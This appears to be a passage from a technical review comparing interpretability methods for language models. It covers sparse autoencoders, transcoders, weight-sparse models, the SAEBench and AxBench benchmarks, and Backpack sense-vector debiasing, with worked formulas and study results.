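Evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in a memorised software licence. The single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these latents changed the prediction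 to "selling". The researchers found no matching latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. The steering result favours the single-layer explanation, but the comparison can't establish which tool was right because nobody knows the model's true circuit for this text.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs is a harder test of an explanation, because the circuit was not pruned to fit those inputs. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues is the best example from a model built to be interpretable. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is nested.

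The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages these detections over all $n$ tokens so far, which gives a depth signal proportional to $b/n$ for $b$ opening brackets. A second head favours the double bracket if this signal exceeds a threshold.

This way of counting has predictable flaws. At 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list gives 2/20 = 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 would separate them. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives only 2/40 = 0.05, so it looks flat. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment makes a flat list look nested.

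The full, unpruned model made both errors. It chose a single bracket to close long nested lists, and these failures varied with the strength of the channel that carries the depth signal. When a comment contained extra brackets, the model closed a flat list twice. This is good evidence that the full model uses the averaging step, even though the researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand to get a readable circuit.

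Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, which may mean that they average brackets too. But they could have failed for another reason, and the researchers did not trace their circuits.

Prediction is also a limited test of mechanism, because two procedures for multiplying numbers can agree on every input while working differently inside. That difference may not matter to someone who only needs to know what the model will do, but it matters to someone who wants to edit the mechanism. The test applies equally to SAE and transcoder circuits, so analysts of both kinds of model could make predictions for the same unusual inputs.

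### Bridges from sparse to dense models

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activations and those of a dense model, so that the sparse model could be used to learn about the dense one. Each attention block and each MLP has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's activations $h_i^{\text{d}}$ to the sparse model's, and its decoder $g_i$ maps the sparse model's activations $h_i^{\text{s}}$ back to the dense model's. The encoder keeps only its largest outputs, so each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The method therefore combines SAEs with a model built to be interpretable, the two approaches that the other experiments compare.

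Training penalises translation errors and also tests hybrid models, which start in one model and finish in the other. If $S_i$ is the rest of the sparse model from point $i$ onwards, $D_i$ is the rest of the dense model, and $y^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's own prediction, the two hybrid penalties are

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\, S_i(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\, D_i(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big).$$

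A low penalty means that switching between the dense and sparse models, in either direction, has little effect on the prediction. Each hybrid switches models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every added block.

The researchers tried the bridges on a four-layer dense model with two steering experiments. In each, they chose a channel in the sparse model's circuit by hand, measured how its activation differed between two prompts, and used the bridge to convert the difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

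$$\Delta h^{\text{d}} = \alpha\,(a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{current}})\, r.$$

Here $a$ is the channel's activation on each prompt, $r$ is the channel's row in the bridge, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength from 0 to 1.

The first channel encoded the type of quotation mark. Changing the channel from its double-quote value to its single-quote value on a double-quoted string steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. The second channel tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon. On code ending in "return True", moving this channel towards its value for "while True" raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply.

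In both trials, the directions found with the bridge had the intended effect on the dense model. The trials are weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit, because a direction for the quote type could change the answer even if the dense model computes the quote type differently. Ablating the matching directions in the dense model and using the sparse circuit to predict the dense model's errors would test more directly whether they share a circuit.

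Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. The sparse model would then need to imitate only a small part of a frontier model's behaviour, which would take far less compute than imitating all of it.

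## SAEBench applied to both kinds of model

Circuit comparisons cover one behaviour at a time and depend heavily on the pruning method. A feature benchmark scores a whole set of units on fixed tasks, so researchers can repeat it on another model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark for SAEs and used it to score more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The benchmark was designed to compare SAEs on the same language model, so researchers have to adapt it somewhat to score a model built to be interpretable.

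### The eight metrics

| Metric | Procedure | Meaning of a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice in the reconstruction and measure the loss | The reconstruction preserves the model's predictions |
| Autointerp | Predict where latents fire from written descriptions | The descriptions fit |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts using one, two or five latents | A few latents identify the concept |
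| Absorption | Check whether first-letter latents miss some words | The latents fire on all the words they should |
| RAVEL | Swap latent values between two entities | One fact changes and the others stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents for biology | The model loses dangerous knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove gender latents from a biased classifier | The classifier relies on profession instead |
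| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the latents for one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |

Sparse probing, described earlier for a single latent, uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession, from five datasets. The researchers pick the latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples and train a logistic regression on those latents.

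The absorption test first trains a probe on the model's activations to find a direction $p$ for, say, "starts with S". Sparse probing then finds the main latents for that letter. On the word "short", these may fire weakly because a latent for the word itself also carries the first-letter information. With $a_i$ for a latent's activation and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, the score is the share contributed by such other latents:

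$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

If the main latent contributes 0.5 and the latent for "short" contributes 1.5, absorption is 0.75.

RAVEL is an editing test, like the earlier one with Paris and Tokyo, that uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. A trained on-off mask selects the latents to swap. The overall score averages how often the target fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation).

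To test unlearning, the researchers find latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and force them to negative values whenever they fire. They try to lower accuracy on questions about dangerous biology as much as possible while keeping accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%.

SCR automates a debiasing method called SHIFT. It starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, all professors are male and all nurses are female. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

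$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

$A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is 0.95, SCR is 0.4.

TPP trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and zeroes the latents most important to one class. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's classifier minus the average accuracy lost by the others.

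### Reconstruction and practical scores

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs that reconstruct activations well with few active latents don't reliably score well on the other metrics. With roughly 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs were the best design on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. But TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. The researchers reported that hierarchical designs like Matryoshka led by 30–40% on metrics such as absorption and SCR.

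Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and autointerp scores. But it made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and lowered SCR for most other designs.

Two of the five Matryoshka wins are on SCR and TPP. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later advised researchers to stop using both. But in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same pattern on artificial activations, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best despite poor reconstruction. The SAE with the lowest splice loss may therefore not be the strongest baseline to compare with a native model.

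### Neurons as a dictionary

An MLP's output has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction:

$$y = b + \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

SAEBench can evaluate a neuron as if it were a latent. The neuron's activation $a_i$ replaces the latent's activation $z_i$, and its column of output weights $v_i$ replaces the decoder direction $d_i$. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues needs little conversion because its MLP output is already a sum of at most eight such vectors. In a weight-sparse model, SAEBench can also evaluate residual channels, with each channel's value as the activation and its axis as the direction.

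SAE directions usually have length one, while output columns vary in length. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its column corrects for this without changing the output. Each gated neuron should again count as two units, one per sign.

The features being compared should also come from the same part of each model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which contains the output of all earlier layers, while a set of neurons covers only what one MLP adds. To make the comparison match, the dense model needs an SAE on the MLP's output or a transcoder for the MLP.

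| Metric | Can it score native units? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Not usefully | Native units reproduce their own layer exactly |
| Autointerp | Yes | Many weak activations lower the score |
| Sparse probing | Yes | The model has to represent the concepts |
| Absorption | Only as a diagnostic | Meaningless units can also score well |
| RAVEL | Yes | The model has to know the facts |
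| Unlearning | Only in capable models | Small models can't answer the questions |
| SCR and TPP | Technically | The scores are unreliable even for SAEs |

Most published native models are too small or too specialised for the existing tasks. Even Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available unlearning test sets. A model trained on children's stories is unlikely to represent professions or Nobel laureates. Researchers would have to write new tasks for its domain, such as detecting whether a story contains an argument, and use the same tasks for the dense model.

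A fair comparison would also have to match the number of units, since an SAE with 65,000 latents has eight times as many as a Sparse Transformer layer. The number of active units is harder to match. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents, but the Sparse Transformer allows only eight active neurons. An SAE limited to eight might score worse because that setting is bad for SAEs. The test should therefore include one SAE matched to the Sparse Transformer, other SAEs at their best settings, and Sparse Transformers trained with more active neurons.

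### A common ceiling for two models

A concept may be harder to read from one model than from another, whatever units the analyst uses. Karvonen and colleagues found this when they compared SAEs on a trained Pythia 1B with SAEs on a randomly initialised copy. A probe on the full residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. The SAEs on the random model still got higher TPP scores, but the researchers warn that such comparisons can mislead because TPP measures changes relative to each model's own starting accuracy.

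A probe on each model's full activations can serve as a ceiling. With chance accuracy at 0.5, the normalised score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{units}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

Suppose a few units reach an accuracy of 0.80 in a model whose ceiling is 0.94, and 0.76 in a model whose ceiling is 0.84. The first model has the higher raw accuracy but the lower normalised score, 0.68 against 0.76. Studies should also report the ceilings, because a model that barely represents a concept can get a high normalised score.

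The full probe is also an alternative to the SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse, including when training data were scarce or mislabelled and when the test data differed from the training data. An SAE is therefore a poor choice for someone who has labelled examples and only needs a classifier. But this doesn't favour native models, because an ordinary probe can also use all of a native model's activations, and may well do better than a probe on a few of its neurons.

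### Dense neurons scored with SAEBench

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test, which compared the neurons of ordinary dense models with public SAEs and transcoders. The test scored both the neurons' full activations and a version that kept only the ten strongest neurons per token. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Lower absorption scores are better.

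| Units | Sparse probing | Autointerp | Absorption | SCR | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 | 0.170 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Randomised model | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons. The probing result is less convincing because the randomised baseline scored higher than the ten strongest neurons and only about 0.05 lower than the SAE. Similar scores therefore don't show that neurons and SAE latents are equally good. The baseline also had low absorption, so low absorption doesn't show that units represent anything useful.

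The autointerp scores are more informative. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closed about 85% of the gap between neurons and SAE latents, both here and in Llama 3.1 8B, so much of the SAE's lead in readability seems to come from ignoring weak activations. The Sparse Transformer study should include a similar baseline, because its dense neurons kept their weak activations while its sparse neurons had none. Thresholding the dense model might bring its score closer to the sparse model's. But its ten strongest neurons would probably account for little of the layer's output, as in Gemma, whereas the sparse model's eight neurons produce all of it.

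RAVEL edits almost never changed the target fact, with cause scores of about 0.01 or less for every method. An SAE on the residual stream of the same model scored 0.68 in Chanin's tests. The edits probably had so little effect because a single MLP writes only a small part of the model's information about a city, so RAVEL may need units from several layers at once.

One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the plain neurons, 32 of the thresholded neurons, 35 of the SAE latents and 23 of the transcoder latents. The transcoder's advantage came mostly from latents for surface patterns such as single words. This was one person's judgement, but it suggests that most units can look meaningless to a reader even when the autointerp score is near 0.8.

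### Probing neurons and transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 probing tasks on eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They ran the same tasks on the models' neurons, split by sign and limited to the strongest. The neurons matched or beat the transcoder in every model.

The transcoders did consistently better on tasks that involved detecting two-word phrases, so the researchers tested 1,500 more phrases. Neurons still did well on the usual measure, with an average AUC (the chance that a text with the phrase gets a higher score than a text without it) of 0.988. The gap between transcoders and neurons appeared only when the researchers looked at the passage that activated each selected unit most strongly. There, transcoder latents fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did.

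A neuron can separate the two sets of texts by firing moderately on the phrase, even if it fires most strongly on something unrelated. High probing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents the concept, and the neurons' better results on the other tasks are limited evidence for the same reason.

More neurons may help. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 92,000 neurons per layer, the best neuron fired most strongly on the phrase in 20.1% of cases. A wide, activation-sparse model might do better still, and the phrase test, which takes little compute, could compare one with a transcoder on a dense model.

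### Chanin's audit

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, tested whether its scores can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. He first evaluated the same Gemma 2 2B SAE five times with different random seeds. If a metric's scores have standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, a difference must exceed about $3.93\,s$ to be reliable at the 95% level.

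| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes version uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each probe by cross-validation. In Ye and colleagues' table, the SAE and the ten strongest neurons differ by 0.010 in autointerp score, which is too small to be meaningful by this rule of thumb.

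He then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. TPP got worse with training in all four SAEs when he removed 50 or more latents. SCR got worse in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of ten latents. In a second set of four very similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the designs. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and the sae-probes scores with one and five latents.

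Chanin's tests on artificial data weaken one possible defence of SCR, which is that training really does spread a concept over more latents, so removing a fixed number should help less. He used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates activations from 16,384 known feature directions, some of which can be active only when a broader feature is. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured their true quality by matching latents to features one to one.

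Sparse probing scores tracked the SAEs' true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on features the SAEs could be expected to learn. TPP scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the standard setting. The correlation for SCR was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500. At SCR's standard setting, a perfect dictionary with the true directions and activations scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs.

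Two architectures can get similar sparse probing scores on easy tasks even if one has much better units. With 16 latents, almost every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

### Metrics for a cross-architecture comparison

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested, and it can be applied to neurons with few changes. A comparison could use many tasks of this kind, probe one or a few units for each, normalise by the full-activation probe, and add the phrase test to check what the selected units fire on. The comparison also needs a random baseline, because sparse probing accuracy fell only from 0.858 to 0.744 when Chanin replaced an SAE's weights with random ones and kept the number of active latents the same.

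Autointerp is usable if a thresholded version of it is applied to dense neurons. But neither autointerp nor probing tests a unit's output direction. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, both scores stayed the same within noise, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A native neuron's output weights are part of the model's computation, but an SAE could score perfectly on both tests with latents that write the wrong directions. RAVEL's overall score can reveal this error, provided that both models can recall the facts being tested and the edited units encode them.

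The smallest reliable differences in the table account only for noise from repeating an evaluation, not for variation between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) measures part of that variation by reporting the 113-task probing scores and RAVEL over five SAE training seeds. With one active latent per probe, the accuracy of one of its SAEs varied by 0.004 between seeds, so differences of a few hundredths between architectures should be detectable if the language models themselves vary as little between training runs.

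## Steering with SAE latents on AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text, to move the text towards a chosen concept. SAEBench's RAVEL test does this for single facts. AxBench applies it to open-ended text and compares SAEs with simpler methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs steered far worse than prompting. Later studies got much better results from SAEs by choosing the latents more carefully.

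### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues tested layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini had written most of these labels. One concept is "references to rental services and associated equipment".

GPT-4o-mini then wrote responses that incorporate each concept, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as examples without it. This gave 144 labelled examples per concept for methods that need training. In the detection task, a method must recognise new texts that contain the concept. Some test texts use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words.

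To steer, most methods add a direction $w$ to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

For an SAE, $w$ is the decoder direction of the latent whose label supplied the concept. Difference-in-means sets $w$ to the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write the example responses.

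The strength $\alpha$ is a steering factor multiplied by the largest activation found for the concept. Stronger steering makes responses less relevant to the instruction, so Wu and colleagues tuned the factor for each concept. They tried 14 factors on ten everyday instructions, picked the factor that scored best on five of them, and reported its score on the other five.

GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it related to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

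$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared evolution to a master artist at work and got ratings of 1, 2 and 2, which give 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The SAE-steered model began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on as if reviewing an event with participants. Its ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give 3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2.

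The lowest score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1. A method with an average of 0.165 therefore scored zero on at least 83.5% of responses.

### The original scores

The table gives steering scores for each site and the average detection AUC over the four sites. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of finetuning that train a small number of added parameters.

| Method | Average steering score | Detection | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
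|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
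| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Full finetuning covered only 20 concepts because it takes a lot of resources. The prompting baseline was more elaborate than a one-line request, since GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept.

Methods that detect a concept well can still be poor at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing latents only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal for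 steering.

Two details of the setup may have lowered the SAEs' scores. The SAEs used on the 2B model were trained on the base version of Gemma but applied to the instruction-tuned one. The labels also tended to describe single words or tokens rather than broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the low scores.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A latent's label can correctly describe when it fires, yet turning the latent up can have a different effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did little, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" in a later layer worked as intended, and the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl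 whose hair was a mess.

They propose an output score to find latents of the second kind. The method first lists the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. It then turns the latent up strongly on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and checks whether the top-ranked of these tokens becomes likely. The score is the change in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. High output scores were mostly found in the last third of the model.

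On AxBench's 9B concepts, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original benchmark. Their own SAE runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The rest of the improvement came from other differences in setup.

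The filter also makes the test easier by dropping concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. In a separate random sample of latents, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filtered score is relevant to someone who can choose among latents, but it overstates how often an SAE can steer towards a concept chosen in advance.

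### The partial rebuttal

AxBench takes both the concept and the latent from the same label, so its SAE score depends on the quality of both the latent and the label. If 30% of labels correctly described what their latents produce, and those latents scored 0.55 while the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.165, the same as in the original result. The average could also be 0.165 if every label were correct but every latent steered weakly.

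Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to separate the two by replacing the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with low output scores, and selected the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.

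On Gemma 2 9B, the selected latents steered about as well as the LoRA reference for several forums, though worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an "alcohol" latent and asked for "good evening" in French, the model's response, "Bonsoir" followed by a warning against excessive drinking, scored 1.5.

This test favored the SAEs in several ways. People supplied the tags, and the selection kept only the 50 best pairs from an SAE with 131,000 latents. The researchers also tuned the procedure using steering results from one layer on seven of the forums. They did not use the other layer or the other four forums for tuning, so those provide a fairer test.

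Jørgensen and Hansen reran the prompting baseline with the new labels, and its score improved too, perhaps because the tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. But they took the LoRA score from the original study, where LoRA was trained on the older, harder concepts. LoRA might also have improved on the new concepts, so the near-tie doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA under the same conditions.

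Easier labels can't explain the whole improvement, though. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, while it remained large with Neuronpedia's labels. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so selecting latents helped too. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that the original study used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The studies more likely differ in how much data they used for this choice. The new study used 15 instructions at a time to pick each strength, and the original used five.

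The rebuttal shows that steering with some latents does produce what a good label describes, so the low average in the original result is not evidence that SAE latents in general can't steer. But a user who wants a particular concept still has to find a latent for it, and there may be no suitable one even if the method works on the 50 best pairs. The result is also limited to Gemma, because the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach.

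The judge is another source of error. Turning up a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge scored the output zero for the concept. A trial with students found no clear bias towards either method, but it was too small to rule out bias.

### Whether more readable SAEs steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more readable latents are also better for steering, which would let researchers use readability scores to predict control. They used 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average autointerp score from SAEBench and an average steering score from AxBench's procedure.

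The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of SAE pairs in which the more readable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Across all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs.

| Active latents per token | Kendall's $\tau$ |
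|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.543 |
| about 80 | 0.352 |
| about 160 | 0.181 |
| about 320 | 0.181 |
| about 520 | −0.219 |
| about 820 | −0.048 |

Only the first value is statistically significant on its own. Each row covers just 15 SAEs across three language models, so differences between the models could explain some of the pattern.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much turning each one up changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. They tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, which probably inflates these gains.

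After selection, $\tau$ was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. That goes further than the evidence, because this second $\tau$ is the correlation between readability and the percentage improvement from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so the most readable SAEs could still have the highest final scores. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs and doesn't test whether the more readable latents within one SAE steer better.

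Jørgensen and Hansen found that their selected latents steered about equally well in sparser and less sparse SAEs. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as conflicting evidence on sparsity. Wang and colleagues measured how well readability predicts steering at each level of sparsity, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the best-labelled latents steer. Jørgensen and Hansen's sparser SAEs also had only about ten active latents per token, well below the range in the table.

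Because the correlation is weak, a native model's high readability score, such as the Sparse Transformer's 0.866, is not enough to predict that its neurons will steer well.

### Extending AxBench to native models

None of these four studies scored a native model on AxBench, and developers of native models report steering results from their own tests. Running AxBench on both kinds of model would require several changes.

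The concepts should come from a source that favours neither model. Neuronpedia's labels are tied to particular SAEs, so they would favour the SAE arm, and a concept-bottleneck model's built-in concepts would favour that model. Researchers could start from a list of topics and keep those that both models can write about when prompted, without steering. For a model trained on children's stories, the list might include rain, dogs and quarrels, and the prompts would be story openings instead of instructions. An arm with no suitable unit for a concept should score zero on that concept, so that the overall score also reflects how many concepts each arm covers.

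Studies should also compare each model's steering score with its own prompting score, because some models are easier to influence than others. At layer 20, the SAE scores 0.191 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.151 on Gemma 2 2B, but these are 18% and 21% of the models' respective prompting scores. Studies should report the raw scores too, as with normalised probing scores. For models without instruction training, the prompt could be an opening passage that already contains the concept.

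Both arms should also get the same labelled examples. In one version of the test, neither arm would get any, and units could be chosen from their written descriptions. In a second, each arm could get the same 144 examples per concept and the same number of candidate units. The labels used to train a concept-bottleneck model should be reported as additional supervision. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 should use the same examples on both models. If ReFT-r1 on the dense model steers better than the native units, someone who only wants control has little reason to choose the native model.

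Fluency needs a different scale, because a small model may write awkwardly without any steering. If its normal fluency rating is 1, even perfect ratings for concept and instruction give only 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. One solution is to replace $F$ with

$$F_{\text{rel}} = 2\min\left(1,\; \frac{F_{\text{steered}}}{F_{\text{unsteered}}}\right),$$

using average ratings on the same instructions. A model whose fluency stays at 1 then gets the full 2, and one that drops from 2 to 1 gets 1. Models that are barely fluent to begin with should be excluded, since the ratio would be mostly noise. The instruction rating needs the same correction.

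The result can also depend on how researchers amplify a unit. Wu and colleagues got an average score of 0.165 by adding a latent's direction but only 0.088 by fixing its activation at a chosen value, although Jørgensen and Hansen used the second method successfully. In a Sparse Transformer, forcing a neuron to fire could either replace one of the eight active neurons or add a ninth. A comparison should therefore try the same interventions on both kinds of model, with strengths scaled to each unit's normal activations.

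## Steering and debiasing through built-in components

Most tests of control in natively interpretable models use the developers' own prompts and baselines. Depending on the model, a person can edit a word's sense vectors, a whole expert, or a unit tied to a named concept. The closest counterpart for dense models is SHIFT, in which a person inspects SAE latents and deletes the ones a classifier shouldn't use. SAEBench's SCR metric automates this method.

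### Sense vectors in Backpack models

A Backpack predicts the next word at position $i$ from a weighted sum of fixed sense vectors, usually $k = 16$ for each word in the context:

$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \delta_{\ell i j}\,\alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell.$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word $x_j$, and the model's transformer sets the weights $\alpha$. The editing factor $\delta$ equals 1 in the unedited model, and setting it to 0 deletes a sense. The score of each possible next word is a linear function of $o_i$, so a sense always favours the same words, and context changes only how strongly.

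*Backpack Language Models* (2023) reported the first debiasing test. It found that sense 10 of many profession nouns, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favours the stereotypical pronoun. The bias score is the larger of $p(\text{he})/p(\text{she})$ and its inverse, averaged over prompts such as "My CEO said that". An unbiased model scores 1.

| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Share of the excess over 1 removed |
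|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | – |
| Transformer, he–she direction removed from the profession's embedding | 6.72 | 5% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 deleted | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by an amount fitted to each profession | 2.16 | 65% |

The transformer baseline is weak because it changes only the input embedding, and later layers can recover the stereotype from what remains. The Backpack edit acts directly on the output. The Backpack was also less biased before the edit, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Each prompt contained a single profession word, so the ratios don't show how the edit affects ordinary text.

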